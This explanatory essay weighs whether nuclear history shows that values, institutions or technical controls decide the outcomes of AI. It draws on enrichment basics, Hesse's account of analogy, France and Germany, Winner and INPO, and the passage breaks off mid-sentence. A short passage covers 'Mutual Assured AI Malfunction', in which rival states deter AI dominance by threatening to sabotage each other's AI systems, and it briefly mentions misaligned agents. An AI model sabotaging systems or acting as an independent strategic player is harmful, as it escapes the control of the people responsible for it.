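# Nuclear Analogies in Arguments about AI Risk: Values, Institutions and Technical Controls

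## How nuclear technology is compared with AI

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a nuclear analogy is an argument that something true of nuclear energy or nuclear weapons is, for the same reason, true of AI. Such arguments are common because both technologies promise large benefits and carry a risk of catastrophe, and because governments have dealt with nuclear technology for eight decades. Some people argue that nuclear outcomes depended more on the values of the people who held the technology, and on the institutions they built, than on locks, fuel limits and other technical controls. They expect the same of AI. Others conclude from the same history that control of uranium and plutonium mattered most, or argue that AI is too different from a reactor or a bomb for the history to apply.

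In public debate, people use the nuclear comparison to support opposing policies. In September 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, quoted President Trump's line "Whoever wins AI wins" alongside the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's 1953 comparison of America and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle. Trump's line is an argument for racing, but Kluth wants the United States and China to slow down together, verify that the other side has done so, and coordinate their regulation. Two months earlier, an assembly of Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders at the Vatican had urged world leaders to halt both the AI and nuclear arms races, as Diaz-Maurin reported in *AI for peace* (2026). *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a Common Dreams opinion piece about the Manhattan Project (the wartime American programme that built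 the first atomic bombs), argues that scientists have real influence over what they build and so bear moral and political responsibility for it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### Reactors, bombs and the material they share

Reactors and nuclear weapons both get their energy from fission. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. When this process sustains itself, it is called a chain reaction. A reactor keeps the reaction steady and turns its heat into electricity, while in a bomb the reaction grows out of control in a fraction of a second.

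About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually in centrifuges. Operators feed uranium gas into fast-spinning cylinders, where the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts to the outer wall, and the gas left nearer the centre goes on to the next cylinder. Nearly all commercial reactors run on fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Uranium above 20 per cent counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is usually 90 per cent or more. Ordinary reactor fuel is no use for a bomb, because a chain reaction needs more material at lower enrichment, which would make the device too big to deliver.

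Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 per cent comes early, so the gap between 5 and 90 per cent is smaller than it looks. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, an operator must remove about 825 of the other atoms to reach 4 per cent and about 965 to reach 20 per cent. Going from 20 to 90 per cent means removing only about 27 more. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) puts the effort of reaching 20 per cent at about 90 per cent of the effort of reaching weapons grade. The same centrifuges can be rearranged to produce either reactor fuel or weapons-grade uranium, of which 25 kilograms is enough for one weapon. Iran is the current example. According to WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026), inspectors believe the country has about 441 kilograms of uranium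 enriched to up to 60 per cent.

The other bomb material is plutonium, which forms when uranium is in a working reactor. A heavily shielded chemical plant can then separate it from the spent fuel. The standard assumption is that a first bomb needs eight kilograms of plutonium.

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) calls lack of access to weapon-usable stocks "the main constraining factor for building nuclear weapons". Anyone who wants a bomb has to produce the material in expensive plants or steal it from someone who has. That gives outsiders something physical to count and guard. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that it stays peaceful. It tracks the material through accounts, cameras and inspections,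 known as safeguards, which would show whether a state had diverted any to weapons.

The world's stocks of fissile material are large, though it is scarce for those who have none. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. States without nuclear weapons had roughly 4 tonnes of that uranium, all under international safeguards. Nuclear-armed states owned nearly all the rest, and almost none of their uranium was under safeguards.

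### Models, weights, compute and agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as questions, into outputs, such as answers. Today's models learn to do this from data. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the companies that train them are called frontier AI companies. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. They hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to carry out long tasks without anyone approving each step.

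Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, that these intentions may belong to a developer, a user, a community or a whole society. People who want AI to follow "human values" therefore still have to specify whose values they mean.

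Writers who apply nuclear ideas to AI usually compare compute to fissile material because both are physical, costly and hard to make. The comparison fits model weights poorly. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences but not its physics, because fission requires rare materials and complex plants, whereas models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights.

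### Technical controls, institutions and culture

The argument about what decides outcomes turns on three kinds of restraint.

| Term | Meaning | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical control | A physical, hardware or software feature that limits what can be done without relying on anyone's good will | The permissive action link, a coded lock that stops anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation | A sandbox, a closed computing environment that cuts an AI agent off from the internet or from sensitive files |
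| Institution | A standing organisation or set of rules, with people and powers, that shapes the use of a technology | The IAEA | The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models |
| Culture | The values, habits and expectations that a group shares, whether a society, a profession or a company | The nuclear taboo, a shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong in itself, whatever their military value | An expectation among a company's engineers that anyone with a safety worry may hold up a release |

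Values, institutions and technical controls overlap in practice. An IAEA camera in an enrichment plant is a technical control, but it protects people only if inspectors watch the footage and governments act on what they find. Safety culture, meaning the habits and attitudes in an organisation that give safety the attention its importance warrants, is a matter of values, but an institution can inspect for it. The body that US reactor operators founded in 1979 to inspect one another does this.

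Because institutions and technical controls overlap, advocates of either can easily claim too much credit for it. Those who favor institutions can credit them with every lock, since somebody had to order it, while those who favor hardware can reply that inspectors couldn't do their work without seals and cameras. It is fairer to ask which part's absence would have changed the result.

### The argument, step by step

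An argument from analogy uses the features that a known case (here nuclear technology) shares with a new case (AI) to support the conclusion that some further feature of the known case will also hold in the new one. The number of shared features is a poor guide to whether the inference is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too.

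An argument by analogy needs a connection between the feature two cases share and the outcome it predicts. Mary Hesse's 1966 account, which still frames the subject, distinguishes horizontal relations, or likenesses between the two cases, from vertical relations, which connect features within a single case. Nuclear technology and AI are related horizontally in that both have peaceful and destructive uses, while the link between a country's regulators and its reactor accidents is a vertical relation. Hesse required that the vertical relation be causal and that the new case has not been shown to differ in anything essential to that relation. On this view, it matters little that a chip looks nothing like uranium. The psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Analogy* (2025) likewise defines an analogy by its shared system of relations, whether or not the things related are alike.

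Hesse's causal condition may be too strict for science in general. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory and guessed that lightning would also be attracted to pointed rods, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Franklin could propose an experiment to test his guess, but testing what prevents an AI catastrophe could mean risking one, so an argument from nuclear history depends much more on knowing the causal link.

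The argument under study can be set out like this:

1. The same nuclear technology led to different outcomes in different hands.
2. The difference lay mainly in people and organisations (their values, their institutions, their culture) and less in technical controls.
3. AI is similar to nuclear technology in the respects that made people and organisations decisive.
4. So the outcomes of AI will also depend mainly on people and organisations.

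Premise 1 is the easiest to support. In 2025 more than 400 reactors in over 30 countries produced a tenth of the world's electricity, according to the IAEA figures in Boston 25 News' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*. In the same year, North Korea was expanding a weapons programme that IAEA inspectors cannot see. But "the same technology" is a loose phrase. A country that imports fuel enriched to 4 per cent has no enrichment plant, and so lacks most of what a bomb programme needs.

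Two camps accept premise 2, the causal claim, but interpret it differently. One credits the values of users and societies. The other credits institutions and their safety culture, and considers good values unreliable without an organisation to support them. People who think that controls on materials and equipment were what mainly limited the spread of nuclear weapons reject premise 2. They argue that most countries have no bomb because they could not get the fissile material, or could not get it unnoticed. They can also object that premise 1 is imprecise. Critics who think AI is too different from nuclear technology dispute premise 3, for example because software is easy to copy.

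AI agents raise a separate difficulty for premise 3. Kluth points out that the scorpions and other stock figures of Cold War strategy all represent people dealing with a technology separate from themselves, and he asks what happens when AI models become players. A misaligned agent would be neither a person nor an organisation, but its actions could still matter a great deal.

The conclusion might be true even if the argument for it is bad. Makrehchi writes that outcomes depend less on technological capability than on the institutional frameworks around it, which is close to step 4, but he draws this lesson from the Industrial Revolution. He draws a different lesson from nuclear technology, about global, irreversible harm.

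### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Researchers do not seem to make this particular argument very often, judging by *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a systematic survey from Uppsala University that reviewed 43 works. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. The survey included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, strategy or regulation. It excluded any that did not engage properly with a nuclear case or made no recommendation for AI. Those rules suit a review of lessons, but they favour authors who found a lesson to draw, so the survey does not measure how many researchers think the comparison misleads.

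The comparisons fall into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first failed attempts at international control. Toby Ord, for instance, notes that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security, and concludes that nobody should put off AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives in the hope that secrecy will give them more time. The second is international security and strategy, where authors borrow ideas about arms races and deterrence. The third is international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is the favourite model but is also often criticised. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where authors look to nuclear power, often alongside aviation, for ways to audit companies, assign liability and learn from incidents.

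Safety culture belongs to that last area. Hatz reports that a central lesson there is that AI developers and regulators should prevent harm by building internal risk management and a strong organisational safety culture. She describes this group of works as relatively new and quite optimistic. No area is devoted to the values of users or of whole societies. The closest topic is norms, which some writers on arms control consider for cases where nobody can verify compliance.

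Hatz's main finding is a defence of the comparison against people who dismiss it because the two technologies differ. She identifies three uses that need no close similarity:

- **A vocabulary for strategy.** Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's systems.
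- **Cautionary lessons.** The Baruch Plan, presented to the United Nations after the war, would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union saw an attempt to lock in American dominance and refused. A plan that locks in one country's lead in AI could expect the same answer.
- **A wider range of options.** Serious people in the 1940s proposed handing the most dangerous technology in the world to an international monopoly, which makes it easier to discuss something as drastic for AI.

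This defence is persuasive for cautionary tales, which can be useful even when the cases differ, and sometimes because they differ. But it does not support the argument in steps 1 to 4, which is a forecast of what will decide the outcomes of AI. The forecast depends on a cause from the nuclear case also working in the case of AI, so the two cases have to be alike in whatever made that cause work.

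Hatz also reports two warnings that bear on premise 2. Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that the nuclear precedent is a sample of one. The second warning is a little too pessimistic here. The nuclear age happened once, but it included hundreds of reactors under different managements and dozens of states that made different choices about the bomb. Comparing them gives about the best evidence available on whether values, institutions or materials made the difference.

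## The view that the values of users and societies decide the outcome

The idea that the effects of a powerful technology depend on people's morals is older than the atomic bomb. In the early 1920s the biologist J.B.S. Haldane wrote *Daedalus*, a hopeful forecast of what science would do for human happiness. The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, replied that science "enables the holders of power to realize their purposes more fully", which is a gain if those purposes are good and a loss if they are evil. Russell thought the purposes of the powerful in his day were mostly evil, so science was doing harm.

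He blamed rivalry for this more than greed. Two oil companies that only wanted money would merge, he argued, just as two football teams that only wanted goals would take turns to score. They compete instead because they want to win. He compared people to domestic dogs, which overeat because their wolf ancestors needed a fierce hunger to survive. Human instincts for power and rivalry formed when people could do less damage with them, and science removed that limit without changing the instincts.

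Winston Churchill made a similar argument. Langworth's *How Churchill Saw the Future* quotes a passage from the 1920s in which Churchill imagined a bomb the size of an orange that could destroy a township. He wrote that mankind had got hold of the tools of its own extermination "without having improved appreciably in virtue". In his 1931 essay "Fifty Years Hence", excerpted in The American Mind's *Celebrating National Winston Churchill Day*, he said it would be better to halt material progress than to let our own apparatus master us, and that science needed to be accompanied by an equal growth of "Mercy, Pity, Peace and Love".

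The line that people now quote most often comes from a fundraising telegram of May 1946, in which Albert Einstein wrote that the power of the atom had "changed everything save our modes of thinking". He was asking for $200,000 to teach the American public a new way of thinking.

None of the three men relied on better values to solve the problem, so they are odd authorities for the view that values decide the outcome. Russell's only solid hope was a world government, which he expected one group, perhaps the United States, to impose by force. According to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, Einstein said in 1945 that atomic energy "has not created a new problem". He thought the problem was the old one, that sovereign states with great power will go to war. According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, he proposed giving the secret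 of the bomb to a world government.

In his final speech to the House of Commons, in March 1955, Churchill defended Britain's decision to build a hydrogen bomb. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, cites the speech as a warning about technical skill outpacing ethical maturity. But in its best-known passage Churchill looked forward to a time when "safety will be the sturdy child of terror", and terror can restrain people even if their morals have not improved.

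### The same view applied to AI

In 2026, political and religious leaders compared AI directly with nuclear technology. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told a summit in New Delhi in February that the real question is what people choose to do with AI today. His most powerful example of humanity facing such a question was nuclear power, which has proved both destructive and beneficial, according to PMINDIA's transcript, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He also likened AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route but leaves the driver to choose the direction.

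The Vatican had already taken a similar position in *Antiqua et Nova*, its 2025 note on AI, which holds that people can direct AI, like other products of human creativity, to good or bad ends. Pope Leo XIV (2026) added the nuclear comparison in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, when he launched his own letter on AI in May. He said that AI, "like nuclear energy", must serve everyone and the common good, and that nobody should separate decisions about technology from conscience and responsibility.

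Neither Modi nor Leo thinks good intentions are enough. Modi also asked for robust oversight, global standards and labels on AI-generated content. Leo said great technical power needs "adequate moral discernment and public control". The view that values alone decide the outcome is therefore rare among people with any responsibility for policy, and its critics sometimes attack a position that almost nobody holds.

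A stronger version holds that values are the underlying cause, because controls and institutions carry out what people already value and decay when people stop caring. Locks, inspectors and treaties matter, but people have to want them, pay for them and refrain from getting round them. A government that wants a bomb badly enough will expel the inspectors, and a company that wants to win a race badly enough will find reasons to skip a test. Refuting this version would take a case in which people's values stayed much the same and something else changed the outcome, not just evidence that a control worked.

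### Whose values?

The claim that values decide the outcome can mean that users' intentions decide it, that a society's values do, or that scientists' consciences do. Writers often treat these as one claim, although each calls for a different AI policy.

India's own nuclear history is good evidence for the claim about users. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later called CIRUS, on the understanding that India would use it for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium made in the reactor for the nuclear device it exploded in 1974. The reactor could serve either purpose, and the owner's intentions decided which. If AI works the same way, governments should concentrate on the people who use it. They would educate users, check who they are before giving them access to dangerous capabilities, and punish misuse, but leave most models widely available. This approach fits Modi's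 preference for openness, since he wants developers to share code so that millions of young people can make it safer.

The worst user of a technology may matter more than the typical one. Suppose that each holder of a technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 0.9 per cent a year for nine holders, the number of nuclear-armed states, and about 63 per cent for 1,000. The numbers are invented and real holders influence one another, but in this example the risk rises about seventyfold even though the average user is just as well-meaning. The view that users' values decide the outcome is therefore most plausible where few people hold the technology or where one person can do only limited damage. It also depends on AI remaining a tool, and the Modern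 War Institute notes that even the doomsday devices people feared in the Cold War had no will of their own.

People who think a society's values decide the outcome focus on what a country as a whole hopes for, fears and will tolerate, more than on individual users. They expect countries with the same technology to use it differently. For AI, this implies giving the public a real say through parliaments, consultations and local decisions about where and how to use it. Leo is closest to this position. According to The Boston Pilot's *Magnifica Humanitas*, he rejects the claim that a "more moral AI" would be enough if only a few people decide what its morality is, and he asks for political involvement that can slow things down. That is a criticism of companies that hope to solve the problem by training good values into their models.

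The claim about scientists is that the people who build the technology decide the outcome even earlier. The Common Dreams article on the Manhattan Project supports this partly with evidence from the 1930s. It cites the historian Peter Kuznick, who found that a generation of American scientists learned from the First World War and the Depression that good science "in a bad world would accomplish little". If scientists' consciences decide the outcome, AI policy should protect whistleblowers, give researchers a right to refuse work, and build professional codes like those in medicine.

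The best nuclear evidence for this claim comes from before the Manhattan Project. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep their results on chain reactions from reaching Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. In 1940 physicists in the United States did withhold papers, including measurements by Enrico Fermi's group suggesting that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, partly misled by a measurement of their own, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. The secrecy may have delayed the German project considerably, though the project also had many other problems.

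Scientists had much less success once governments were in charge. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* recalls that in 1949 Oppenheimer, who chaired the committee that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, fiercely opposed the hydrogen bomb as a weapon of genocide. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, other physicists did it, and the United States tested the first device in 1952. Oppenheimer could only give advice, whereas Szilard's group had controlled something nobody else could easily supply.

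AI researchers now face a similar choice, and some who share the same convictions have chosen differently. Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 to warn the public that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed with him about the danger and put the risk at more than 10 per cent within ten years, but he was still working at the company and said it was trying its best. Conscientious researchers can reasonably disagree about whether it helps to leave or to stay. Coxon himself said that companies keep building because they are racing each other, which suggests that one person's resignation won't change much.

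Another difference, according to Mint's October 2026 column *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer*, is that the US government started and oversaw the atomic project and controlled the technology afterwards, while private companies started AI and funded it themselves. This gives researchers at AI companies more influence than Oppenheimer had, at least while no government can overrule them. It also leaves fewer safeguards if their consciences fail, which is the columnist's main worry.

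### France and Germany

The comparison between France and Germany is probably the best-known evidence that a society's values decide the outcome. The two countries are neighbours with similar incomes, and both built reactors from American designs. Framatome in France worked under a licence from the American company Westinghouse, as Siemens in Germany once had. Most reactors in both countries were pressurised water reactors, which use water under high pressure to cool the fuel. From 1989 Framatome and Siemens designed a reactor together, the EPR. France has built one, at Flamanville, but Germany never ordered any.

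| | France | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors at the start of 2011 | 58, all pressurised water | 17, of which 11 pressurised water |
| Nuclear share of electricity in 2010 | About 75 per cent | About 22 per cent |
| Response to the Fukushima accident of March 2011 | Ordered safety upgrades and kept the reactors | Closed eight reactors within months and set dates for the rest |
| Nuclear share of electricity in 2024 | About 67 per cent | None |

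Germany and France both watched the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and neither had suffered one like it. The German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close all the country's remaining reactors by the end of 2022, though the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until April 2023. In France, leaders since Charles de Gaulle had linked nuclear technology with national independence and prestige, while many Germans associated it with nuclear war and an overbearing state. A natural conclusion is that each country's nuclear policy reflected what its society wanted.

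But this reasoning can easily become circular. Someone who infers French enthusiasm for nuclear power from the number of French reactors cannot then use that enthusiasm to explain the reactors. The two countries also differed in other ways that could have produced the same result.

Dependence on imported energy is an obvious explanation for why some countries built more reactors than others. When oil prices jumped in 1973, France was generating about two-fifths of its electricity from oil, nearly all of it imported, and was running out of cheap coal. Pierre Messmer's government announced a huge reactor programme within months. West Germany had large coal reserves and generated well over half of its electricity from coal, so it had less need to hurry. This explains why France built so much more in the 1970s and 1980s. It doesn't explain Italy as well, which had as little domestic fuel as France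 but voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and had closed all its reactors by 1990. Scarcity therefore gave governments a strong reason to build reactors, but it didn't decide whether they would.

Party politics explains a lot of the timing. Germany's Greens entered the national parliament in 1983 with only 5.6 per cent of the vote because the country awards seats in proportion to votes. In 1998 they joined a government that passed the country's first law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. Angela Merkel's coalition extended the reactors' lives in late 2010 but reversed that decision a few months later, after Fukushima and just as her party was losing a rich southern state to a Green premier. German values can hardly have changed twice in half a year. France's two-round elections make it hard for a small party to win seats alone, but the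 French Greens also influenced policy when a larger party needed them. In 1997 they joined a coalition that closed the Superphénix, an experimental reactor that used plutonium fuel.

France had a large anti-nuclear movement as well. Tens of thousands of people marched on the Superphénix site in July 1977, and a police grenade killed one of them. In a 1986 study of protest in four democracies, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued that a movement's effect depends on how open the state is to it and how well the state can impose its decisions. French governments could keep building despite the protests because a single state-owned utility built the plants and parliament had little say. West Germany's political parties were not much more open to protesters, but its courts and regional governments could delay projects for years.

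Values still matter, since Fukushima would not have led Germany to close its reactors if most Germans had been happy with them. But given its political system in the 1970s, France would probably still have built its reactors even if its public had shared German opinion, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that values alone decide the outcome. The comparison supports the weaker claim that a society's values affect the outcome when its institutions give people a way to act on them.

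Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim made a more careful case for the influence of a society's values in *Containing the Atom* (2009), which compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. They introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a country's shared picture of the society it hopes to build through science and technology. This picture shapes the projects the country takes on. American officials presented the state as a responsible regulator that would contain a technology that could always run out of control. South Korean officials presented nuclear technology as a means of national development, which the state would import, master and build into its own plans. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these pictures explain why the two countries reacted so differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the rise of anti-nuclear protest.

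This avoids some of the circularity, because they identify each country's picture of the atom from what officials said and did early on, then look at how the country handled later shocks. The two countries' technology is also well matched, since South Korea's first power reactor was a Westinghouse design. But rival explanations remain. South Korea has almost no oil or gas of its own, and authoritarian governments ran it until 1987, so protesters had few ways to stop nuclear projects. American utilities were cancelling orders before Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and demand was growing more slowly than expected. In 2017, eight years after the article, a new South Korean president announced a phase-out of nuclear power, and his successor dropped the policy in 2022. If a national picture of the atom was steering policy, elections could still change that policy considerably.

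### Winner's objection

The political theorist Langdon Winner attacked the assumption behind all of these comparisons, that a technology is neutral until someone decides how to use it. In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" he described two ways a technology can be political. The first is that its design can settle a dispute in one group's favour. California's tomato-harvesting machines, for example, suited large farms and drove thousands of small growers out of business, though Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. The second is that a technology can require a certain kind of authority, or at least suit that kind much better than others, whatever its users want.

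Winner's clearest example of a requirement was the atomic bomb. It is so destructive that its owner has to keep it under a strict, centralised chain of command that is closed to outside influence, and Winner thought this would hold in democracies and dictatorships alike. He also worried that if recycled plutonium became an ordinary commercial reactor fuel, the fear of theft would give governments a standing reason for background checks, surveillance and perhaps worse. Officials with good values would not prevent this, because they would be the most anxious to stop a theft.

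The best reply is to separate the authority needed to run a technology from the authority that governs the society around it. Winner knew of this distinction and thought that authority might spread from the technology to the society. Nuclear history suggests that it often doesn't spread very far. American and French nuclear weapons are under the command of presidents whom voters can remove. France has separated plutonium from spent fuel on an industrial scale for decades, with guards and considerable secrecy, and it is still a democracy. Winner also accepted that societies can decline to adopt a technology in the first place, which fits the values view rather well. Germany eventually gave up reactors, but refusing a technology is much harder when a rival is building it.

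His objection applies to AI more easily than to most technologies, because developers build goals and assumptions into a model before any user touches it. Leo accepts part of it. Shafiabady (2026), in *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical*, quotes Leo's statement that "technology is not simply a tool" and his warning that AI takes on the characteristics of the people who "devise, finance, regulate and use it", a list that puts users last. Kevin O'Brien, a Jesuit commentator, similarly says in The Dialog's *Pope Leo XIV calls for human dignity to remain central in AI* that AI is not morally neutral because of how people construct it. Common Dreams' *AI as War, Surveillance, and Environmental Disaster*, a 2026 opinion piece, goes further, calling AI a military tool by origin. That overstates the case, since the internet also came out of military research and most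 people use it for other things.

Winner's stronger claim, about authority, could also apply to AI. If governments conclude that the weights of the most capable models are as dangerous as plutonium, they will want vetted staff, guarded buildings and tight secrecy, even if everyone involved is committed to democracy. Anyone who proposes to treat AI like fissile material should explain how outsiders would still hold the people guarding it to account.

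### Can anyone change values on purpose?

Even if values do decide the outcome, it doesn't follow that anyone can use this fact. In 1924, Russell imagined a secret society of physiologists who kidnap the world's rulers and inject them with a substance that makes them kind. He thought this would work, except that the physiologists would have to take the drug first. Otherwise they would rather earn titles and fortunes by injecting recruits with ferocity. People who lack kindness don't want to produce it, so even a perfect method of producing it would go unused.

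The atomic scientists' attempt to change how people thought went badly at first. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* recounts that, days after Hiroshima, the journalist Freda Kirchwey called for a revolution in "men's thinking" to match the one in science. The physicist J.D. Bernal was gloomier, noting in the same magazine that the public knew little about atoms but a lot about how men behave. Einstein and his colleagues then campaigned across the United States. A year and a half after his telegram, Einstein (1947) wrote in *Atomic War or Peace* that nothing had made the world safer from war since the first bomb, while much had made war more destructive.

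Russell's dilemma is a little too simple, however. Voters and company boards can change who holds power without improving anyone's character. Values can also spread because they are profitable, as in one of Russell's own examples. Early Quaker shopkeepers charged fixed prices because they thought it dishonest to ask for more than they would accept. Customers found this so convenient that the Quakers grew rich. Other shopkeepers could have adopted fixed prices out of self-interest, but none had been shrewd enough to do so.

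An AI company with a reputation for caution might likewise attract customers and staff, and push its rivals to copy it. The Irish Times' *Pope Leo urges new rules to ‘disarm’ artificial intelligence* (2026) describes Anthropic as trying to stand out as the "ethical" AI company. But while the Quakers' honesty cost them nothing in the end, an AI company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose business. Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted at the launch of Leo's letter that commercial pressures can conflict with doing the right thing, and asked for moral voices "that the incentives cannot bend".

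Campaigners sometimes succeed in changing how a society views a technology, and they may have helped create the nuclear taboo. The German anti-nuclear movement is a clearer case, but it took decades. Farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in February 1975. Germany's first phase-out law came 27 years later, and its last reactor closed after 48 years. Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI covers a much shorter period, the next ten years.

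## The view that institutions and safety culture decide the outcome

People can set up an organisation much faster than they can change what a society values. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and by December the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The companies still employed much the same people, who still wanted to make money, keep their jobs and avoid embarrassment. On the view that institutions decide the outcome, it doesn't matter much that these motives stayed the same, because good institutions use inspections, rewards and penalties to get people with ordinary motives to act safely.

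The physicist Alvin Weinberg had argued years earlier that nuclear power would depend on its institutions. He directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 1955 to 1973 and, according to the note printed with his *Salvaging the Atomic Age*, held or shared the patent for the first light-water reactor, the type most nuclear power plants use today. In a 1971 lecture, which *Science* printed in 1972 as "Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy", he said that nuclear scientists had made a Faustian bargain with society. They offered a nearly inexhaustible source of energy and in return asked for "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people were not used to.

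Vigilance mattered because safety systems work only if people maintain them and respond properly when something goes wrong. Longevity mattered because nuclear waste contains plutonium, which takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. Weinberg saw a precedent in the armed forces, where what he called a "military priesthood" guarded against accidental use of nuclear weapons.

Better reactor design can reduce how much a society depends on its institutions, though probably not to nothing. Nuclear Green (2010), a blog that quotes the lecture, argues that Weinberg's own laboratory had already made his bargain potentially obsolete by developing the molten-salt reactor, whose fuel is dissolved in hot liquid salt and can drain into a safe tank without anyone's help. But a molten-salt reactor still produces waste and needs competent operators. Weinberg was fond of that reactor, and he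 had popularised the phrase "technological fix" in the 1960s, so he had nothing against engineering solutions. Yet he repeated the passage about vigilance and longevity in *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (Weinberg, 1996), the Japanese translation of a sequel he wrote after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

### What safety culture means

Weinberg's lecture did not explain what vigilance means in a control room. A group of experts that advises the head of the IAEA introduced the term "safety culture" in its review of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. People soon used the term in many senses, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4. The definition covers the attitudes of both individuals and organisations, and makes attention to safety "an overriding priority".

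Nobody can inspect an attitude directly, so the group described the practices that good attitudes should produce:

- **Governments** give regulators enough staff, money and legal power, and protect them from undue interference.
- **Company leaders** state in writing that safety overrides production and schedules if necessary. They also set up a separate unit that checks safety and reports to senior management.
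- **Managers** don't base rewards on output alone. They encourage people to report their own mistakes, and avoid punishing them in ways that would make them hide the next one, though they still discipline gross negligence. They also invite experts from outside to review their work.
- **Individual staff** ask before a task what could go wrong and what they would do about it. They follow procedures, stop when something unexpected happens and pass on what they learn.

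This view is mostly about incentives. An operator who loses a bonus by shutting down a reactor has a reason to hesitate, even if she cares a great deal about safety. A manager can remove that reason by changing the bonus, without improving the operator's character.

The experts expected companies to respond, "But this is what we do already", so they supplied questions to test this, such as whether staff follow procedures when a quicker method is available. They also suggested counting unplanned shutdowns and overdue repairs. These checks matter because people can easily use "poor safety culture" in a circular way, inferring it from an accident and then citing it as the cause. An assessment is much more useful if it is made before an accident.

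### How INPO works

INPO has made such assessments since the early 1980s. Before Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies had little to do with one another. *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, examines how this changed. Rees carried out well over a hundred interviews for the book, and he writes that officials remembered each company as an "island unto itself".

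Companies learned from the accident that one operator's failure could ruin them all, since it would turn the public against nuclear power and bring new restrictions on every plant. In 2010, 26 companies ran the 104 reactors in the United States, an average of four each. If every reactor had been equally risky, the average company would have controlled less than 4 per cent of the risk of the next accident, and other companies would have controlled the rest. Even a selfish executive therefore had good reason to care how other companies ran their plants.

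The commission that investigated Three Mile Island for President Carter told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict government regulation. INPO was the industry's answer. One of the fullest accounts of how it works comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered it as a model for oil companies after the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico. At that time the process had these steps:

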